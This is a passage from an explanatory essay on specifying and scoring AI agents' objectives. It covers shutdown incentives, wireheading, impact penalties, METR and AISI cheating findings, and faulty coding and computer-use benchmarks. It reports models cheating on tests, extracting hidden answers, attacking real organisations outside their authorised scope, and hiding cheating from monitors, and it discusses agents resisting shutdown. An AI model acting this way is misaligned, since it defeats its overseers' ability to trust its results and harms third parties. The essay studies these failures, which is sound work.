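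The even split depends on counting choices that have no effect. If a switched-off robot could pick only the null action, there would again be one possibility against 64. We have to decide whether a switched-off robot still acts in the model, and either choice would be reasonable.

These counts help explain the dispute over coherence. If a robot's utility is over observations or states, its coherence is evidence that it will stay on, under the same conditions as the theorems. Coherence alone gives no reason to expect this if the utility is over actions, as it is in the any-behaviour construction.

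But an objective over actions isn't automatically safe. The even split is a count over arbitrary utilities, and designers rarely pick arbitrary ones. A robot that gets a point for each twitch, and can't twitch when off, has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

### What an agent gains by tampering

Xu and Hubinger sort utilities by whether they score the environment, the agent's observations, its internal states or its actions. Each kind gives the agent a reason to change something different:

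| What the utility scores | Example | What the agent can gain by changing |
|---|---|---|
| environment states | a machine that maximises the number of paperclips | the outside world |
| observations | a game player that values the score it sees | its sensors or the picture they receive |
| internal states | a "happiness bot" that cares only about being happy | its own memory or processor |
| actions | a "twitch-bot" that cares only about twitching | whatever limits its later actions, if it cares about them |

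A cleaning robot that values clean floors gains nothing by covering its camera. If it values only the sight of clean floors, covering the camera with a picture of a clean floor works as well as cleaning. If it values an internal record that the floor is clean, it can edit the record. Researchers call these two kinds of tampering wireheading, after the idea of wiring a brain's pleasure centre to a battery.

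Xu and Hubinger consider the term "wireheading" confused. They argue that an agent that values observations succeeds by its own standard when it sees a fake picture, and that by the same standard an agent that values the environment is missing an easy opportunity, so any mistake is the designer's. Shah attributes wireheading to agents that maximise the total reward they will receive, however they obtain it. He cites Daniel Dewey's argument that the problem disappears if an agent uses its current scoring system to evaluate proposed changes to that system. A robot that currently values clean floors would then see no benefit in switching to a system that gives full marks to dirty ones.

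Scoring actions doesn't remove the problem if the agent plans ahead. Xu and Hubinger describe an agent that maximises the total approval its actions receive from a human overseer. This agent has a reason to manipulate the overseer and to avoid shutdown, since it earns no more approval once it is switched off. They suspect a safe agent may need to be myopic, meaning it never gives up reward now to get more later.

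A designer usually can't determine from behaviour which kind of utility an agent has. Xu and Hubinger imagine a woman, Alice, who refuses to enter a perfect virtual world. The natural explanation is that she cares about the real world, but she could also care only about her observations and intensely dislike the observation of entering the simulation. Training has the same difficulty, because a reward for actions that people approve of also rewards creating situations in which people approve. Xu and Hubinger therefore suggest that training may have to reward what goes on inside the agent, which would require better tools for examining it.

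### When does an achievement task end?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a finite goal doesn't by itself make an agent stop. This weakens one reason for thinking an achievement task is safer than an open-ended utility, which is that the agent can finish it. Suppose a courier is 99% sure that it has delivered the right load. Checking again, and making a second delivery if the first was wrong, would raise the probability of success to 99.5%. A courier that maximises this probability will check again, and will keep checking for as long as each check raises the probability further.

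The argument assumes that the agent can't be certain it has reached G. In the basic model, the agent can see when it has reached G. Further work then doesn't change the score, so the agent is free to stop or continue.

Penalizing effort gives the agent a reason to stop. Suppose that success is worth 1, each check carries a penalty of 0.0001, and each check halves the remaining doubt, starting from 1%. The sixth check adds about 0.00016 to the probability of success, which is more than the penalty, but the seventh adds only about 0.00008, so the agent stops after six. The penalty discourages only the kinds of effort it applies to, however. If it applies to the courier's own fuel but not to other people's time, the courier may wake the client every hour to confirm that the load is still there.

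Even a limited goal can lead an agent to use vast resources. Turner and colleagues recall an example from AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined that a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, might turn the whole planet into computing equipment. A single proof would complete the task, but more computers would improve the chance of finding it.

A designer can instead accept any agent whose probability of success is at least 99%. Our courier may then stop without making the check. But an agent that makes a thousand checks, or takes over the client's building to guard the load, also passes. The threshold doesn't rank the agents that meet it, so the result depends on how the designer or the search procedure chooses among them. A search that starts with simple plans that use few resources will probably find a modest one, but because of the search order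 rather than the threshold.

If the designer wants the agent to stop, the task has to require it. For example, a run could pass only if the load arrives within ten moves and the courier takes the null action at every move after that. Any later check would make the run fail. However, the courier also couldn't repair a mistake it discovers on move eleven without failing. The condition also doesn't restrict what else the courier does in the first ten moves, so it could use them to set up another machine that keeps checking.

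### What does a maintenance task give an agent reason to prevent?

Idle satisfies "never spill" by staying at the dock, because only the courier can cause a spill in its world. If visitors carry coffee through the building and the task is to keep the floor dry, staying at the dock no longer guarantees success. If visitors spill something on one day in a thousand, the floor stays dry for a year with probability 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. A courier could raise this to about 96% by cutting the daily risk to one in ten thousand, either by putting lids on the cups or by locking the visitors out.

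The courier has a reason to reduce the risk for as long as the task continues, and this can include a reason to prevent its own shutdown. If it can prevent some spills only while it is on, shutting it down lowers the probability of success. Shutting down the original courier raises the probability of success, because a courier that is off can't spill anything.

The difference depends on where the danger comes from. A designer can make the safe, passive behaviour optimal again by changing the task to "never cause a spill". The states then have to record who caused each spill. That is easy if the courier drops a cup, and harder if it startles a visitor who drops one. The narrower task also doesn't suit a guard or a fire alarm, whose purpose is to prevent harm from other sources.

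### Damage outside the list

Combining an achievement task and a maintenance task as "achieve G while avoiding B" protects only what B lists. Suppose a vase is in the courier's way. The courier has a 90% chance of delivering without a spill if it goes around the vase, and a 91% chance if it knocks the vase over. If B lists only spills, an agent that maximizes its chance of success will break the vase. A designer who adds the vase to B may still forget the lamp beside it. A rule against changing anything would be too strict, because it would forbid the delivery itself.

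Turner and colleagues use the counting argument to suggest that optimal agents tend not to break a vase immediately, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. But this is a tendency across many reward functions, and a courier whose particular objective gives vases no weight could still break one.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner discussed a method that he developed for this problem, called attainable utility preservation. The designer doesn't list everything of value. The agent receives a penalty for changing its own ability to achieve a range of other goals. A Q-value measures how well the agent can achieve a goal if it takes a given action in a given state, so the penalty for action a in state s can be

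λ × average over the other goals of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, wait)|

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. For instance, suppose there are ten other goals, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and breaking the vase lowers the Q-value of one by 0.9. The average change is then 0.09. The courier would gain 0.01 by breaking the vase, so it goes round if λ is above about 0.11. If an ordinary delivery changes the average by 0.3, however, the courier stays at the dock once λ is above 3, because the penalty is then more than the 0.9 it can expect from delivering.

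The penalty covers a vase that nobody listed and also discourages large gains in the agent's power, since gains are changes too. But the designer has to find a suitable λ and set of other goals. If none of these goals involves the vase, even indirectly, the agent receives no penalty for breaking it. The method also measures what the agent can do, which may differ from what matters to the people in the building.

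### Preferences about more than the future

Many of these problems arise when an agent cares only about future states. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. One that cares only about future states tends to resist, because a correction would make its preferred future less likely. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (Byrnes, 2021) argues for building agents that care about some future states but also about how events unfold, including whether people remain in control.

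A run utility can express a simple version of this idea. It can give a run 0 if the robot ever disables its off switch, and otherwise a positive score that depends on the final state. The robot then does best by leaving the switch alone, even if disabling it would lead to a better final state. A utility on final states couldn't do this unless the states recorded who disabled the switch. But the rule doesn't cover other people disabling the switch, so the robot might still persuade a visitor to disable it.

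A commenter on *Consequentialism and corrigibility* objected that the idea isn't new, because earlier papers on corrigibility already defined rewards or utilities on histories. On this view, preferences over future states may be a simplification from thought experiments rather than a limit on past proposals. Byrnes accepted the correction, but replied that prominent researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still seemed to expect powerful AI to care purely about long-term consequences.

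It is harder to ensure that the other preferences prevail when they conflict with the goal. As a comment in *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* notes, caring about the future leads to instrumental convergence unless other concerns override it. The designer faces the same choice as with spills, between a finite penalty that a good enough result can outweigh and an absolute rule that makes even a tiny risk unacceptable. Byrnes's proposal gives the designer more to specify, and whether it works depends on how well that is done.

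### Preferences only between runs of equal length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a different restriction for agents that people may need to shut down. The agent has preferences between runs that last equally long before shutdown, but no preference between runs of different lengths. A courier would prefer delivering to failing in a four-move run, but would have no preference between either of these outcomes and any two-move run.

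Having no preference between two things is different from finding them equally good. If a long run A and a short run B were equally good, a slightly better long run, A+, would be better than B. Under Thornley's proposal, the courier prefers A+ to A but has no preference between either of them and B. No run utility can represent this, because it would have to give A and A+ the same score as B while giving A+ a higher score than A. The proposal therefore gives up the completeness axiom.

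Agents usually choose between gambles rather than certain runs, so Thornley adds a rule for comparing them one length at a time. If one option is at least as good as another for every length, and better for some, the agent doesn't choose the worse one. For example, a courier can leave its off switch alone or spend fuel on blocking it:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Average score if early | Average score if late |
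|---|---|---|---|
| leave the switch alone | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| block the switch | 0.01 | 1 | 9 |

An ordinary maximiser blocks the switch, because 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 9 = 8.92 is more than 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. Thornley's rule ignores the chance of early shutdown and compares scores only between runs of the same length. Leaving the switch alone scores higher at both lengths (2 against 1, and 10 against 9), so the courier leaves it alone. This result depends on blocking lowering the score. If the switch stood in the way of the fastest route, removing it might improve the score for every length, and the rule would then favour removing it.

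The main objection to incomplete preferences is that they seem to let an agent make itself worse off by its own standards. The courier could swap A+ for B, since it has no preference between them, and then swap B for A. It would end up with A even though it prefers A+, which it had at the start. Critics add that capable agents would have a reason to fill in the missing preferences to avoid such losses, and might then begin to care about when they shut down.

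Defenders reply that the agent can avoid the loss by remembering what it gave up and refusing anything worse. After swapping A+ for B, it would refuse A. It can do this without ranking long runs against short ones. This answers the claim that incomplete preferences must lead to losses, but it doesn't prove that training will produce an agent with the right gaps in its preferences, or that the gaps will last. Even if both happen, the courier's preferences between runs of equal length are unchanged, so if it would have broken a vase to deliver its load, it still has the same reason to do so.

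## How are today's AI agents told what to do, and how are they judged?

Most of today's AI agents are language models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes them as powerful general-purpose models with added software for reasoning, memory and tool use. People give these agents objectives in ordinary words, such as "submit my travel expenses" or "fix this bug". A request like this leaves most details open and doesn't include a procedure for deciding whether the agent has succeeded.

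Researchers who train or test agents therefore usually pair the request with a formal check. In *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, Yin and Feng (2026) define a task as a request in words, an environment, and a check that returns success or failure. Each task in OSWorld, a set of test tasks on desktop computers, likewise has an instruction, a saved starting state for a virtual computer, and a script that inspects the final state and returns a number (*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, 2026).

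The request and the check can disagree in two ways. The check may fail a run that a reasonable reader of the request would accept, or pass a run that such a reader would reject. Which mistakes are likely depends partly on the kind of check:

| Check | Form of objective | Example of what it measures |
|---|---|---|
| final-state test | run predicate that depends only on the last state | whether the repaired program passes its tests |
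| graded score | state utility applied to the last state | how many fields of an expense claim are right |
| whole-run rule | run predicate that depends on all states and actions | whether the agent ever left its assigned network |

### One set of runs, three scores

In June 2026, the nonprofit research group METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a set of software tasks. METR summarises such tests as a 50% time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the time a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time, and not how long the agent can keep running. METR (2026) obtained three very different horizons from the same runs:

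| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

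Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It solves 40 honestly, passes 30 by cheating, and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 70% if only the result matters, but 40% if a run must also be free of cheating. Each rate applies a different run predicate (a pass-or-fail condition on runs) to the same runs, and only the second predicate depends on how the agent got its result.

Discarding the cheating runs leaves 40 successes in 70, or 57%. This figure is the probability of an honest success divided by the probability of not cheating. A ratio of two averages like this isn't the expected value of any run utility, and it can give a dishonest agent a high score. An agent that cheated on 99 of 100 tasks and honestly solved the other would score 100%. In METR's case, discarding runs also left no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the wide confidence interval.

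Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard method, measures how often the model completes work within the rules. Measuring what the model is capable of is harder, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. We can't tell from the run alone whether it could have, just as we can't tell from the courier's run whether the courier could have got back out of the storeroom.

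METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that this requirement didn't change its conclusions.

### When the test is wrong

In METR's case, some successes came from cheating, but a test of the final state can also misjudge honest work. SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks released in 2023, takes problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes two hidden sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other already passes on the old code and is run again to check that the change hasn't broken existing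 features.

In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to select 500 of the better problems, called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of them that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. Overall, 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description:

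- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one case, they imported a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered extra features. One description asked for a single fix, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three problems.
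- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The auditors chose problems that a model often failed, so we can't apply the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. But they still found about 82 faulty problems, which is 16% of all 500. A programmer who did exactly what each description asked, and failed all the faulty problems, would score at most about 84%, while the best models had reached 80.9%.

Some models passed faulty tests anyway because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them shows that it remembered a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

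OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they would have missed any broken tasks that the filter overlooked.

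This audit also found tests that were too weak to reject incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Weak tests are probably harder to notice than overly strict ones, because people are less likely to report an undeserved pass than an undeserved failure.

Judging by the scores, some passes seem undeserved. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher rate is about 587 passes, but by the lower count only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 passes were on broken tasks. Some of these may have been correct solutions that happened to match the tests, while others may have been incomplete fixes or copied answers.

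The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, the company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the known fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor blocked access to the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

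If the model had failed every task where it looked up the fix, its score would have dropped to about 32%. It could therefore do most of these tasks without looking up the answer, although it may have remembered some fixes from training. Removing the shortcut and rerunning the test is a direct way to find out whether an agent that cheated could have succeeded honestly.

Tests of agents that operate computers have similar faults. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and judged 23 of these verdicts (15.3%) to be wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the check rejected its result, and in seven the task was impossible or broken. One task was to report the battery percentage on a virtual computer that had no battery data.

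The error rate varied with the kind of check. On WebArena, which compares answers and web pages with expected values, five of 23 recorded failures were actually successes. On WorkArena, which checks specific records in a business system, the review found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs. These samples are small. Dong and colleagues also looked only at failures, so their audit doesn't show how many recorded successes were wrong.

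### Full marks or part marks

A more accurate test still needs a rule for how much credit an unfinished task earns. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) presents a harder successor to OSWorld with 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim using emails, receipts and bank records. A skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and the script compares the final state with all of them. Only the final state counts, so an agent that enters the right amount and later overwrites it gets no credit for that amount.

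Each task i receives a score sᵢ between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the formulas for the two overall scores on N tasks:

Partial = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains that a task counts towards the binary score only if all its checkpoints pass. This turns a utility into a condition in the way described earlier, with the threshold set at the maximum score.

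When OSWorld 2.0 appeared in June 2026, the best model was Claude Opus 4.8, with a binary score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. By late November, Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* with 44.33% and 77.67%. A second entry for the same model at the same effort setting scored 31.43% and 68.31%, so small differences between models may not mean much.

The two scores together show how close an agent came to completing the tasks it didn't finish. In its best entry, Claude Opus 5 completed 44.33% of tasks, which contributed 44.33 points to its partial score. The remaining 33.34 points came from the 55.67% of tasks it didn't finish, so it earned about 60% of the credit on those tasks on average.

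A binary score falls quickly as the number of checkpoints grows. An agent that passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with probability 0.97 would complete about 44% of tasks (0.97²⁷). With probability 0.78, it would complete about one task in a thousand. Claude Opus 5 passes roughly 78% of the checkpoints but completes 44% of the tasks, so its errors must be concentrated in certain tasks. This concentration makes it more useful than its partial score would suggest, especially if someone can predict which tasks it will finish.

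The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. One Claude Opus 5 entry, at "high" effort, scores 36.89% binary and 68.92% partial, and another, at "xhigh" effort, scores 33.33% and 73.11%. An employer who must submit each expense claim without checking it should prefer the first, which completes more tasks. Someone who will finish the work by hand may prefer the second, which earns more partial credit, provided that the checkpoints reflect how much work remains.

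Even the rules for calculating an average can affect the result. *RSIAgent* averages over 82 of the tasks and counts one of them as zero because a setup failure left it without a valid score. This decision alone can change the average by up to 1.2 percentage points.

Neither score measures how much effort a success took. Yin and Feng describe a request to replace one icon on a web page with another, which took a capable agent several minutes because it reread much of the project before changing two lines. They define the right amount of effort as the least that achieves a chosen probability of success, where effort combines time, text processed, tool calls and files read. In a simulation with 121 editing tasks, one agent started with a small plan and expanded it only when a check failed. It completed every task, as did the strongest alternative, but with 85% less effort. The simulation assumes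 that every agent can make the edits, so the saving may differ for real models.

### Staying within bounds

Harm done on the way to a good result, like the courier's spills, doesn't lower a final-state score. In *OSWorld 2.0*, one agent uploaded a software project as asked but also exposed a secret access key stored in one of the project's files. Another agent noticed that the disk had only about 398 megabytes free, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled it. The benchmark reports such side effects separately from task completion.

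The same paper examined 216 runs, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each attempted all 108 tasks. When the agents ran into difficulties, they extracted hidden application data in about 14% of tasks and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%. It is debatable how many of these were violations. A person who wants a spreadsheet corrected may not care whether the agent used the menus, but a bank would object if an agent read hidden data from the bank's website.

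Sometimes whether an agent stays within its permitted limits matters more than whether it completes the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills on what it describes as controlled, simulated networks, where the agent has to find a protected piece of data inside the simulation. In July 2026, AISI ran one such challenge 122 times with several models. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations in ten of those runs (about 8%). Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for some.

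The 8% combines several models, so it isn't the rate for any one of them. The models also ran in unusual configurations that were not commercially available. OpenAI adds that the request listed the networks the agents could attack and named some systems as out of scope, but didn't explain which uses of the open internet were allowed. AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. A human tester would probably have understood that real organisations were off limits. An agent has to get such limits from its request or its training, unless the environment makes it impossible to cross them.

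Newer models are not clearly better at staying within their authorised scope. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better at this than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But AISI found in September 2026 that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

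Both findings can be true, because an agent's likelihood of breaking a rule also depends on its environment. Ordinary coding tasks give an agent different opportunities to break rules than a simulated attack does. A company choosing an agent therefore needs a violation rate measured in a setting like its own.

### Who reads the whole run?

Applying a whole-run rule requires examining every action, and these runs can contain hundreds. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, another language model reads the agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions, looking for actions that are outside the task's scope or prohibited by the rules. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had already identified. Because the monitor can still miss cases, AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

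Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time, and more capable models did not consistently cheat more. AISI takes this as a sign that training methods matter as well as capability. In one case, a setup error had made the task impossible. The model tried so persistently to get around this that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test systems, which set off a security alert.

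AISI found that asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable, though it would be easier than reading the whole run. Models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left out the cheating too. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

A monitor's rare errors can add up over a long run. Suppose it wrongly flags one acceptable action in a thousand, and each error is independent. If any flag counts as a failure, then 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%, of runs made up of 300 acceptable actions will fail. A person can review the flagged runs. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms, but it would also let more violations through. AISI also checks runs by hand for its published capability results.

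Using the monitor's verdicts as rewards in training carries another risk, because an agent can avoid penalties by hiding what it does instead of behaving better. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train its model against the model's written reasoning. METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since it might have learned to evade detection. A low violation rate is therefore better evidence of good behaviour if the agent never had the chance to learn what the monitor misses.

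### Rules written as formulas

A designer can write the limits in linear temporal logic instead of relying on a monitor to interpret a request. De Giacomo and colleagues write the travel expense process described earlier as 18 formulas, with language-model agents among the intended users. One formula requires that the next event after each submission is a decision on the type of travel, and another requires that approval or denial leads to the end of the process.

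In this approach, a "guardrail" is the set of strategies that an agent may freely choose from, given the rules of the process and its goal. A simpler method is to block each forbidden action as the agent attempts it. That can enforce a safety property such as "never approve an undocumented claim", but it can't make an idle agent eventually approve a good claim.

The expense example also shows that an agent can follow every formula and still do something the company doesn't want. The traveller decides whether to label a trip "customer-facing" or "internal". The expense handler has to approve well-documented customer-facing claims, but a manager may deny any internal one. A traveller with good documents and an internal trip therefore does better by calling it customer-facing. The process can't verify the label, so the false claim satisfies all 18 formulas.

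De Giacomo and colleagues prove results about when suitable strategies exist and how hard they are to find. They assume that every agent can see the full history, but a language-model agent that works from screenshots often can't. Someone also has to determine whether statements in the formulas, such as "the documentation is good", are true in a particular case. A program can check that a receipt is attached, but judging whether it supports the claim may require a person or another language model. *OSWorld 2.0* bases 11.53% of its total score on such judgements by a language model. Its designers accept each of these checks only after it has consistently distinguished correct results from similar incorrect ones.
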